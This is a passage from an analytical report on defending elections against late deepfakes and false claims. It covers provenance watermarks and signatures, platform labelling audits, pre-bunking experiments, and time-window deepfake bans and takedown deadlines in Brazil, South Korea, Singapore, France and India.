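P(genuine, given no record) = 0.5 × (1 − s) / (0.5 × (1 − s) + 0.5) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

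| Genuine clips with a readable record | Chance that a clip without one is genuine |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

In the first row, a missing record barely changes the chance that a copy is genuine, which is probably close to the situation with eyewitness video today. The last row describes a source that signs everything it issues and whose signatures nearly always reach the audience. If platforms strip 60% of that source's records, *s* falls to 40% and an unsigned copy has a 38% chance of being genuine, so the viewer has to look for the original.

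A missing AI watermark is evidence that a clip is genuine, but usually weak evidence. If 45% of fakes carry a readable mark and genuine clips never do, a clip without a mark has a 65% chance of being genuine, up from 50% before the check. But someone trying to deceive voters can choose a generator that adds no mark. If only 5% of such fakes carry one, the chance is 51%. OpenAI is right to have its public verification tool make no definitive claim when it finds no signal (maxrave.dev, *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*).

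### From the generator to the viewer's screen

SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and people had used Gemini to check for its watermark 50 million times, according to daily.dev's summary of Google's announcement. That is one check for every 2,000 marked items, so most viewers will benefit from the marks only if platforms read them automatically and display the result.

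Records of capture seem to be much rarer. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to write them for photographs in its own camera app, and Google has extended the feature to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. Meta plans to label such camera-made pictures and videos on Instagram, Search Engine Journal reports. No one seems to have published an estimate of the share of news photographs or eyewitness videos that carry a record.

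Platforms have been poor at passing origin information on to users. In 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. Only 169 (33%) were correctly labelled. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55% correctly. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were still inconsistent.

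The percentages don't show whether a platform destroyed the mark during upload or received it and ignored it. C2PA acknowledges that platforms without support for the standard may routinely remove or damage its records. It proposes storing a copy of each record online and using a watermark to find it. If there is no watermark, software can search by the picture's general appearance, but such matches are approximate and C2PA recommends that a person review them. That review brings back some of the delay the record was supposed to avoid.

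When the chain works, it is faster than any correction by people. Since May 2026 YouTube has automatically labelled the synthetic videos it detects, and PPC Land reports that uploaders can't change labels based on SynthID or C2PA signals. A label present from the first view reaches the whole audience on that platform, whereas a Community Note usually arrives after most viewers have gone. But at the rate in the 2025 audit, two in three posts would have had no label.

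People can also remove marks deliberately. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim only to make attacks difficult and expensive. Wu and colleagues cite an August 2026 study in which researchers stripped watermarks from AI-generated images. They also note that people can run downloadable models on their own computers, where an online service's controls don't apply.

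### Signing official statements

Records and signatures are best suited to short deadlines when one institution signs everything it issues. Suppose an election office has signed every announcement for a year and has told local newsrooms to expect this. On the morning of the vote, a video appears in which the head of the office says polling stations will close three hours early. Without analysing the video, an editor can see within seconds that the signature is missing and hold the story while phoning the office.

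Several signing systems of this kind already exist, although most do not use C2PA. The simplest is an institution's website, because the browser checks the site's certificate before showing the page. The US Government Publishing Office signs PDF copies of federal documents, and the European Union has signed the electronic edition of its Official Journal since 2013. Starting in 2024, Microsoft offered political campaigns a tool for adding Content Credentials to their media. There seem to be no public figures on how many voters checked them.

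In the United States, authorised agencies also sign emergency alerts, and the federal alert system checks each signature before passing the alert to broadcasters and phone networks, so the public doesn't have to. In January 2018 an employee in Hawaii used this system to send a false warning of an incoming missile. The warning came from a real agency with valid credentials, and phones did not receive a correction for 38 minutes.

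The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire also showed that a signature is only as reliable as the signer's own checks. American phone companies sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest level of assurance, although the caller had no right to use the number displayed. The company later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

Signing would still have made some of the earlier fakes harder to spread. If AP had kept its signing key separate from its Twitter password, the hackers who stole the password in 2013 could not have signed their message, and trading programs that required a signature would have ignored it. The fake RTÉ bulletin in Ireland would also have lacked the broadcaster's signature, but viewers would have noticed only if they knew that RTÉ signed its real bulletins and Facebook preserved and displayed the signatures. An institution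 also has to sign its urgent statements as consistently as its routine ones. If it posts even one unsigned emergency notice, people learn to accept unsigned notices.

Wu and colleagues recommend that companies confirm a notice with its supposed issuer through an authenticated channel instead of relying on logos, seals or reference numbers in the image. They mention fabricated Chinese notices of an executive's appointment and a company's dissolution, both made to look like official documents.

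Signatures can't help with a recording like the one in Slovakia. Nobody signs a private conversation, so a missing signature doesn't show whether the recording is fake. A signature also doesn't make an institution honest. The White House could have signed its doctored picture of Levy Armstrong, and the signature would have been valid.

### People who film under threat

A protester who films police violence may need to convince viewers that the video is real without letting the police find out who made it. A record of the time, place and device helps convince viewers but can also help the police identify the protester. In *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), Witness raised this problem and warned that people who can't use such technology, or don't dare to, might find that nobody believes their footage.

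C2PA replies to the first objection that the system is opt-in and that a record need not identify the photographer. In its specification, it "strongly" encourages developers to let people control whether a record includes certain information. Older C2PA guidance also allows an editor to remove particular entries, with a note in the new record that something is missing. A newspaper could therefore receive the full record, check it, delete the location and sign the version it publishes. The public would then have to trust the newspaper rather than the camera, much as it already does when journalists use anonymous sources. This doesn't protect someone whose phone the police seize before the video reaches the newspaper, and C2PA doesn't require developers to offer these controls.

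The objection about disbelief is harder to answer, because leaving out the record makes a genuine clip less believable once most other people include one. In the table above, when 90% of genuine clips have a readable record, a clip without one has only a 9% chance of being genuine. The best answer is to compare a clip with others filmed in similar circumstances. If only 5% of people who film under a repressive government dare to keep the record, its absence from such footage is still almost no evidence of fakery, however common records are elsewhere. A hurried viewer probably wouldn't make that distinction.

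### What the law requires

The EU and California now both require companies to mark AI-generated images, video and audio in a way that software can read.

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking duty starts for newly released AI systems, along with the duty to disclose deepfakes | Providers of large AI systems must add hidden marks and offer a free detection tool |
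| 30 September 2026 | | The law extends to smaller providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty extends to systems released before 2 August | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must detect standard provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | | Makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to mark what they record |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. The marking duty has two starting dates, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Generators released before August fall under the later date and have been subject to the duty for only a few days, too short a time to judge compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that companies can demonstrate compliance by following a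 voluntary code of practice. Google signed the code on 24 July, and PPC Land reports that the code's requirement for interoperable detection takes effect on 2 February 2027. Such detection could spare fact-checkers from trying each company's tool in turn.

California amended its AI transparency law less than two months after it took effect. The amendment, SB 1000, removed the threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A hidden mark must contain the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, so viewers will depend even more on platforms to read the hidden one. The duties for platforms and device makers come from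 an earlier amendment, which BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summarises.

The amendment also addresses part of the privacy objection. It generally bars the free checking tool from revealing personal information found in a file unless the person concerned agrees, and it bars providers from demanding more personal information than they need to comply.

Neither law will do much to stop a determined forger. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks, but someone who would fake a candidate's voice is unlikely to respect it. The European duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't cover personal, non-professional use of AI. California's rules for licensed AI systems are also slow for an election, because they allow up to a week to restore missing marks or stop using the system. A provider who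 learns that a customer has disabled the marks has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the customer. A customer who is notified then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system.

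## Warning people in advance

A leaked recording of a private conversation has no signature to check, but officials and journalists can prepare people before it appears. Pre-bunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. In the earlier formula for people still misled at the deadline, a correction works through its reach (*r*) and persuasiveness (*p*), while pre-bunking should lower *b*, the share of viewers who believe the fake. It can be finished before the decision window opens, so it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone can check the file.

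### A weakened dose

Warning people in advance draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* compares the method to vaccination. A virus too weak to make anyone ill can still trigger antibodies, and a misleading argument too weak to change people's minds can still make them think critically when they meet the full-strength version. Inoculation therefore involves warning people that somebody may try to mislead them, then showing them a weakened example and refuting it. In an experiment on climate change, researchers gave participants counter-arguments and warned them that some political actors mislead the public. This partly protected participants against the misinformation they saw afterwards.

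With late fakes, organisers can prepare people for one particular item, for a technique, or for any false claim about a procedure.

| What people learn in advance | Example | What the organisers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A particular fake is coming | "A video of the president surrendering may appear, and it will be false" | What the forger is planning |
| How a technique works | A short film about scare stories | Which techniques forgers tend to use |
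| How an official procedure works | "If a candidate withdraws, the election office will announce it on its website" | The procedure |

Warning people about one fake does little to protect them against others, and a forger who reads the warning can change the plan. Teaching people the techniques forgers use covers more fakes, but viewers have to recognise the technique themselves, perhaps months after the lesson.

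Voters can use facts about procedure without having to judge whether a file is genuine. An Irish voter who knew where to find official news of a candidate's withdrawal could have checked the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly, however convincing it was. Such facts also help against rumours that involve no AI, like those about the broken ballot scanner in Westchester County. They would have helped little against the Slovak recording, because no official procedure could show what Šimečka had said in private.

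### The surrender video of March 2022

The best-known warning about a particular fake came from Ukraine, in the first days after Russia's full-scale invasion.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | The government's Center for Strategic Communication warns that a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering may appear |
| 3 March, morning | Ukrainian media report similar warnings from military intelligence and the Center for Countering Disinformation |
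| 16 March, about 12:30 | A false surrender message runs along the bottom of the screen on the television channel Ukraine 24 |
| 16 March, by 12:59 | A news site reports Zelensky's video reply |

The first date comes from a *Wired* article in the AI Incident Database, and the times on 16 March come from Petrenko's *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts* (2022). If the written message first ran at about 12:30, Zelensky replied within half an hour. Hackers also put the deepfake video on the channel's website, but nobody seems to have published the exact time. The *Russian War Report* (2022) from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, says only that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a copy about two hours after the file was created.

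The warnings had most of the elements of an inoculation. IMI's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022) reproduces one that asked readers to imagine seeing Zelensky surrender on television, then told them this would be fake and Ukraine would not capitulate. According to Balachuk (2022), in *Intelligence*, military intelligence explained how face-swapping works and said its own staff had put their faces into James Bond clips. It also joked that Ukrainians had already stocked up on popcorn for the Russian "masterpiece".

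When the video came, Ukrainians ridiculed it. The warning may not have been the only reason, because the fake was also very poor. Zelensky's accent was wrong and his head and voice seemed unnatural, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh ranked it among the worst deepfakes ever made, in a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2022). The warning had described a fake "almost indistinguishable" from a real video, and even an unprepared audience would probably have found this one easier to reject.

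The quick reply is another possible explanation. Sam Gregory of Witness thought that both the warning and the reply had slowed the video's spread in the West, while John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab pointed to the reply and how unconvincing the video was. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter also removed the video. Nobody compared Ukrainians who had heard the warning with those who hadn't, so the warning's effect can't be separated from these other influences. A convincing fake released when Zelensky couldn't appear on camera would have tested the warning better.

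The reply did not persuade everyone. Some commenters on the Russian social network VK, where accounts spread the surrender message, guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind. They had presumably missed the Ukrainian warning or had no reason to believe it.

### Facts about voting in the United States and Brazil

The strongest experiments on elections test the effect of giving people facts about procedure. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States and one in Brazil. Participants in the pre-bunking groups read an introduction and four short articles about safeguards, such as protecting ballot drop boxes and certifying voting machines. In the American experiments, each of these articles set a rumour beside the facts. Comparison groups read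 about topics such as sauces and hiking.

The first American experiment took place shortly before the 2022 midterms, with 3,772 participants. The Brazilian experiment had 2,949 participants and took place four months after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidential election. The last experiment took place in January 2023, with 2,030 people from the first American experiment.

| Experiment | Share of participants who | Comparison group | Pre-bunking group |
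|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | said Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| US, 2022, Republicans only | said the same | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Brazil, 2023 | were confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% |
| Brazil, 2023 | believed false statements about the election | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| US, 2023 | believed false statements about elections | 19.5% | 12.3% with a forewarning, 10.6% without |

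The forewarning in the last row told readers that politically motivated groups were trying to confuse voters. It didn't help, although inoculation theory treats it as essential. Pre-bunking had a statistically significant effect on five of six measures of confidence and perceived fraud without the forewarning, and on none with it. Carey and colleagues conclude that the effects came from the factual information. That seems right, though their results are weak evidence that a forewarning does harm, because the two versions differed clearly on only one of the six measures.

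When the researchers questioned the first American group again in December 2022, one to two months after the articles, pre-bunked participants still believed there was less fraud than the comparison group did, but the gain in confidence was no longer detectable.

These participants read more carefully than most voters would. They had to stay on each page for at least ten seconds, and anyone who failed a comprehension question had to reread the article. The experiments measured only beliefs and attitudes, not whether people voted or what they shared. The results show that facts about procedure can reduce false beliefs about fraud in general. But nobody saw a fake afterwards, so the experiments didn't test how well those facts protect people from a convincing video two days before a vote.

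### Training people to spot deepfakes

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans: written tips on common signs of a deepfake image, pictures of those signs, a game, repeated practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes such images. The training improved participants' ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, without reducing their trust in real images.

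This is unusually encouraging, since *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* describes most attempts to improve human detection as unsuccessful. But participants in a detection test know that some of the images are fake, while somebody scrolling through a feed may never wonder whether an image is real. Training based on visible flaws will also become less useful as image generators improve. People taught to look for deformed hands or garbled lettering could even find a flawless fake more convincing.

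Warnings attached to a particular deepfake have a modest effect in experiments. One test in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that they worked better when participants had learned that the person shown was highly credible. But the warning appeared on its own for at least five seconds before the video, and real warnings are often easier to miss.

### A 19-second advert on Instagram

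Outside the laboratory, campaigns have mostly taught people to recognise manipulation techniques. In February 2025, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed 375,597 Instagram users in Britain aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advert warning them about emotional manipulation (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). The advert used an invented headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer".

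One to ten days later, the researchers showed a new invented headline to people who had watched at least half of the advert and to a control group who had not seen it. They asked both groups in a poll whether the headline was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma.

| | Control group | Watched at least half the advert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poll (403 answers per group) | 38% correct | 60% correct | 21 points |
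| Five months later (432 and 244 answers) | 44% correct | 66% correct | 22 points |

A 21-point gain that lasted five months is impressive for such a short advert. But fewer than 1% of the people who saw the first poll answered it, and people were not assigned to the groups at random. The control group consisted of people born in certain months, which is a reasonable substitute for a random draw. But the other group included only people who had chosen to keep watching, and they may already have been more interested in the subject.

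The poll also asked only which label was right, not whether people believed a headline. Guessing would have given 50% correct answers, so most of the control group presumably misunderstood the terms. People who had watched an example of fearmongering may just have learned which label to pick.

Van der Linden and colleagues measured one kind of behaviour, clicks on a link to more information. After the advert, 0.31% of poll displays led to a click, nearly three times the control group's 0.11%. These clicks are weak evidence of what people do when they meet a fake. Google paid for the study, and its Jigsaw unit helped to design the campaign.

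Van der Linden and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment on YouTube that randomly assigned users to see short pre-bunking videos and quizzed them within a day. The videos raised correct recognition of techniques by about 5% to 10%, well below the Instagram gain. Google has since shown such videos to hundreds of millions of people.

It is less clear that people use these lessons without a quiz to prompt them. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated feed and found only a limited benefit. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation made misinformation less believable but had no clear effect on people's intention to share it.

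No election authority seems to have run a comparable field test, and there seems to be no study of whether pre-bunking changed how people voted after a fake appeared late in a campaign.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People who have just heard about deepfakes may start to doubt genuine videos. Hany Farid worried about this after the Zelensky fake, predicting that some viewers would wonder whether the president's next television appearance was real. If pre-bunking has this effect, it increases the liar's dividend, and it could make people ignore a genuine emergency message.

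A warning can help people tell fakes from genuine clips, or it can just make them more likely to call any clip fake.

| | Fakes rejected | Genuine clips rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50 | 20 | 65% |
| After, if people are only more suspicious | 69 | 37 | 66% |
| After, if people discriminate better | 69 | 20 | 74.5% |

Researchers separate the two effects with a measure from signal detection theory:

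d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine clips rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 69% becomes about 0.5. In the example, d′ is about 0.8 before the warning. It stays there if people only become more suspicious and rises to about 1.3 if they discriminate better. A study that showed participants only fakes would find the same improvement in both cases, from 50% to 69%. The Instagram poll has this weakness because it didn't include a genuine headline.

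Suspicion does more harm outside the laboratory, where most clips are genuine. If 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, the suspicious viewers in the table reject nine or ten more fakes than before, but also about 160 more genuine clips.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell true information from false or only makes them more sceptical. Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation* that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed earlier experiments and found that inoculation had made people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. A second study found the same with new data. Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total and found that games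 and videos improved discrimination without making people generally more suspicious.

Likewise, in the 42 pooled studies, inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. General suspicion would have lowered both. On balance, inoculation probably improves people's judgement of written news. But Stafford describes the 33 experiments as the supporters' own, and other researchers who pooled a similar number found no improvement in people's ability to tell real news from false, so the question isn't settled.

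For video, the evidence on general warnings is less favourable. Clark and Lewandowsky compared general and specific warnings in one of their experiments on filmed confessions. Americans watched a man admit to taking a bribe, either in a deepfake or in a genuine recording of an actor using the same script. They rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Warning before the video | Rating after the deepfake | Rating after the genuine video |
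|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The general warning made people rely less on the genuine confession too, but it didn't make them more likely to say that the video they had watched was fake. They seem to have trusted video in general less, without reaching a judgment about this one. The rating fell further for the deepfake than for the genuine video, which may mean people could partly tell the two apart, but with about 40 people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

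Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. That seems right for a bare reminder that deepfakes exist, because it gives people a reason to doubt but no way to check. But participants in Geissler and colleagues' study, who learned what to look for, kept their trust in real images.

Specific warnings also carry a risk, because they can discredit genuine recordings. When the researchers told participants that the genuine video was a deepfake, the guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. An official who wrongly warned about an authentic recording would therefore make the person in it seem much less guilty.

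General suspicion is a greater concern where people already have good reason to doubt what they see. Mohamed suggests showing people AI-generated examples to teach them what the technology can do, but urges caution in Sudan because this could increase scepticism about AI. That risk matters because, in an example he gives, the public rejected Mubarak Ardol's false claim that a genuine recording was AI-made.

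### Who hears the warning and who believes it

Protection fades as people forget the lesson. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research showing that inoculation gives more modest protection than a medical vaccine and wears off fairly quickly without reminders. The five-month result on Instagram may be an exception because the advert taught only one technique, which is easier to remember than several, or because the more motivated viewers answered the later poll.

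Election offices can plan around a known date. They can publish the facts before early voting opens, which in Sweden means more than 18 days before election day, and repeat them in the last week. Nobody knows when the next false report of an explosion or a collapsed bridge will appear, so warnings about those would have to continue indefinitely.

Few people pay attention even when a campaign reaches them. Only 45,285 of the Instagram users, or 12%, watched at least half of the advert. If all of them had gained the full 21 points, about 9,700 more people would have recognised the technique, or 2.6% of everyone who saw the advert. The campaign was still cheap, since at $8.25 per thousand displays, its 889,000 displays would have cost about $7,300, or roughly 75 cents for each additional person who recognised the technique.

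The earlier worked example illustrates how low reach limits pre-bunking against a late fake. Without pre-bunking, 253,125 people were still misled at the deadline. If pre-bunking had prepared 12% of the audience and halved belief among them, a generous assumption, about 238,000 would still have been misled. Preparing half of the audience would have reduced that to about 190,000, a better result than stopping every copy of the fake after six hours.

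Some people hear the warning but distrust its source. In the 2023 American experiment, 41.3% of Republicans in the comparison group believed false statements about elections. Pre-bunking cut that share to 19.7% without the forewarning but only to 24.4% with it. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, explains in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people in a polarised setting who are warned that somebody may mislead them can become more sceptical of the message itself.

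A message from their own side may persuade voters more easily. In the 2022 American experiment, another group read statements by Republican judges and officials who had accepted Biden's victory. In that group, 43.8% of Republicans called Biden the rightful winner, compared with 38.5% after pre-bunking and 32.5% in the comparison group. In Brazil, however, statements by Bolsonaro's allies worked less consistently than facts about procedure. Such allies can be hard to find in the last days of a campaign, whereas an election office can prepare its facts months ahead.

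The American articles used material from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body that no longer helps states respond to election misinformation. State and local election offices can still publish the same kind of facts, but many will have to find the staff and the audience themselves.

Voters also have good reason to be wary of some warnings. A politician who learns that an authentic recording is about to leak could announce that opponents are preparing a deepfake. This would look to voters much like Ukraine's warning, and fact-checkers would have nothing to examine until the recording came out. Facts about procedure are harder to abuse this way, because anyone can compare them with the published rules.

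## Election laws tied to the calendar

Months before a vote, election offices can publish facts about procedure, and lawmakers can write rules for the days when nobody has time to check a file. A time-window ban forbids certain synthetic media during a set period around a vote. Other laws give judges or platforms a fixed number of hours to deal with a reported fake. Many countries also have a much older rule, the silence period, which bans campaigning or election coverage just before voting.

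### Brazil's last 72 hours

Brazil's highest election court, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), also writes the campaign rules, and its judges unanimously approved new ones on 2 March 2026. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids publishing, republishing or paying to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. The ban covers the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after the end of voting ("término do pleito").

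Press summaries differ on when the 72 hours start. Under the resolution's wording, the ban for the first round, on Sunday 4 October, began at 5 p.m. Brasília time on the Thursday, 72 hours before the polls closed, and ended at 5 p.m. on the Monday. Someone who counted back from the opening of the polls at 8 a.m. would start the ban nine hours earlier and think that an AI video posted at noon on the Thursday broke the rule. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the changes, wrote in his explanation only of 72 hours before the vote, without specifying whether to count from the opening or the closing of the polls.

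At other times, campaigns may use synthetic media if they label it, but not deepfakes. The TSE (2026) says this permanent ban covers synthetic audio or video in election propaganda that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to favour or harm a candidacy. Enforcing it can take much longer than a campaign. In *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), decided in May 2026, some 19 months after the vote, the court refused to overturn a ruling against a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, whose video made international public figures seem to support him.

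Nunes Marques wanted the 72-hour ban to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical time. Coutinho (2026) reports in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* that another TSE judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, also defended preventive measures against deepfakes.

### Synthetic and new

Under the 72-hour ban, a judge only has to decide whether AI made or altered the clip, whether it uses the likeness of a candidate or public figure, and whether it is new. The judge does not have to decide whether the clip is false, which could require finding out what somebody said in a private meeting. A true statement in a cloned voice therefore breaks the rule, and so does a labelled video in which a candidate's avatar reads the candidate's own manifesto. Many cases are easy to decide under this test because campaigns often admit that they used AI.

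Someone still has to detect synthetic content when nobody admits that it is synthetic. With the Slovak recording, asking whether it was synthetic was practically the same as asking whether it was false, and AFP took six hours to publish an answer. The ban could even make detection harder in one respect, because it also covers content that AI has only altered. In NewsGuard's test, detectors disagreed widely about lightly edited photographs. Brazil's labeling requirement exempts edits that improve picture or sound quality. The new ban doesn't repeat that exemption, though a judge might well apply it.

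The resolution doesn't define "new" either. A synthetic clip posted on Wednesday can presumably stay online, but it is unclear whether a shortened version posted on Friday counts as new. A campaign with an AI attack video now has a reason to release it before the Thursday deadline, which gives opponents and fact-checkers three days to respond. That may be the ban's most useful effect, although a forger willing to break the law can still wait until Saturday.

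Platforms must remove banned content immediately, on their own initiative or on a court's order, and can share legal responsibility if they don't. They must also remove copies of anything a court has already ordered removed, without waiting for another order. If it would be too difficult for the complainant to prove that a clip is manipulated, the judge may shift the burden of proof to the person responsible for the clip, who then has to explain how they used AI and show that the information is true.

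The election lawyer Alberto Rollo welcomes this change, but told The Rio Times that even forensic analysis can't always identify AI manipulation with certainty. Some disputes may therefore outlast the campaign. The resolution also exempts messages sent consensually in private or in restricted groups. This protects ordinary conversation, but WhatsApp and Telegram are the main channels for political content in Brazil, and a fake can reach many people through small groups.

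### Longer bans in South Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore also tie bans on synthetic media to the election calendar, South Korea through Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act and Singapore through a 2024 amendment to its election laws.

| | Brazil | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 72 hours before the end of voting | 90 days before election day | Issue of the writ that calls the election |
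| End | 24 hours after the end of voting | Election day | Close of polling |
| Material | New synthetic content with the likeness of a candidate or public figure | AI-made campaign material that is hard to tell from reality | Realistic election advertising, digitally made or altered, that shows a candidate saying or doing something they didn't |
| Must it be false? | No | No | Yes |

South Korea bans realistic AI campaign material during the 90 days before an election, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Before that period, campaigns may use such material if they label it. In 2025 the country held a presidential election 60 days after its Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office, so the ban covered the entire campaign.

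Singapore's ban lasted 18 days in 2025, from 15 April to 3 May. It depends on whether the candidate really said or did what the clip shows, so officials have to determine that, which Brazil's ban does not require. They can start from a declaration by the candidate, who is more likely than anyone to know. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration risks a fine or the loss of the seat, which makes the declaration more credible than a denial that carries no penalty.

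The right length for a ban depends on when people vote. Brazilians vote in person on a single day, so a ban covering the last 72 hours protects every voter from fakes that appear in that time. In the American midterms, the same ban would have started after tens of millions of people had voted. A 90-day ban covers early voters too, but it also prohibits a labelled AI advert that opponents would have had three months to answer.

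### Two days for a judge, three hours for a platform

Article L. 163-2 of the French electoral code lets a candidate, a party, a prosecutor or anyone else with a legitimate interest ask a judge to stop a false claim from spreading online. It applies from three months before the month of a national election until the vote is decided. The judge has 48 hours to rule, and the appeal court has another 48. A presidential election is due in April 2027, so the procedure becomes available again on 1 January that year.

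The judge can act only if the claim is inaccurate or misleading, could distort the vote, and is being spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, added that both the falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious. It excluded opinions, parodies and mere exaggerations.

The first case, in May 2019, did not involve AI. Two politicians asked a Paris court to order Twitter to remove a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, wrote that protesters had attacked a hospital. The court refused, finding that Castaner had exaggerated a real incident and that nobody had shown the tweet was spread artificially or on a massive scale.

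These conditions protect genuine recordings, but they also exclude the fakes that are hardest to identify. A judge can hardly call a recording obviously false while specialists are still examining it. The fake Irish bulletin would easily have counted as obviously false, but it came from one account and had 30,000 views, which might not count as massive or automated distribution. 48 hours can also be too long, since the Slovak recording appeared 43 hours before the polls opened.

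India sets a much shorter deadline, but it applies to platforms. Since 20 February 2026, its Information Technology Rules have given them three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or a government notice, down from 36. If someone complains that a post impersonates them, for example with a morphed picture, the platform has two hours. These deadlines apply all year. In 2024, India's Election Commission told parties to remove deepfakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning about them.

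Using the repost half-life of 6.25 hours from earlier, the simple model gives these shares of reposts that happen before removal:

| Notice reaches the platform | Removal after 3 more hours | Removal after 36 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 28% | 98% |
| 10 hours after the first post | 76% | 99% |

The shorter deadline can prevent most of the spread if the notice comes quickly. But a platform can't repeat AFP's six-hour analysis in three hours, and it risks losing its legal protection if it is late, so its safest choice is to remove whatever the notice names, true or false. This is a serious weakness when the notice comes from a government whose own party is standing for re-election.

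### When the candidate has to stay silent

Silence periods give voters time to think without being lobbied, and they discourage last-minute attacks that leave no time for a reply. French law also directly forbids candidates to raise a new point of controversy too late for their opponents to reply usefully before the campaign ends.

An anonymous account can ignore silence-period rules, but a candidate or broadcaster who breaks them can be identified and penalised, perhaps by losing a licence. The law can therefore restrict replies to a fake more than the fake itself. In Slovakia, the moratorium restricted politicians and the media while the recording spread. The Macri video in Buenos Aires also appeared during a silence period.

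Pre-election silence can also limit harm. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, two days before the French presidential run-off, hackers released a large collection of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Minutes before the official campaign ended at midnight, his team said in a statement that the leak mixed genuine documents with false ones. The election commission asked the media not to report the contents, and most French outlets held back. Their restraint probably helped Macron, but it would have helped him just as much if the files had revealed a real scandal.

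In the worked example from the beginning, 281,250 people believed a fake and a correction reached 20% of them. If a silence period cut that reach to 5%, about 21,000 more people would still be misled when they voted.

An exception for corrections could reduce this problem. Ireland went further in 2024, when its media regulator dropped the moratorium that had kept broadcasters from covering an election in its last hours. One argument for the change was that falsehoods could spread online while broadcasters had to stay silent.

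A narrower exception would let the person in a clip, the election authority and news organisations say whether it is genuine and how they know, as long as they don't ask for votes. It would have to let journalists report findings that a recording is real. Otherwise, a candidate could use the exception to call an authentic recording fake, and nobody could contradict them until the polls closed. No one should need permission first, because waiting for it would use up the time the exception is meant to save. Courts could punish abuse afterwards. Candidates might still stretch the rule to get on the evening news, for instance by answering a crude fake that hardly anyone had seen.

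### What happened in Brazil in October

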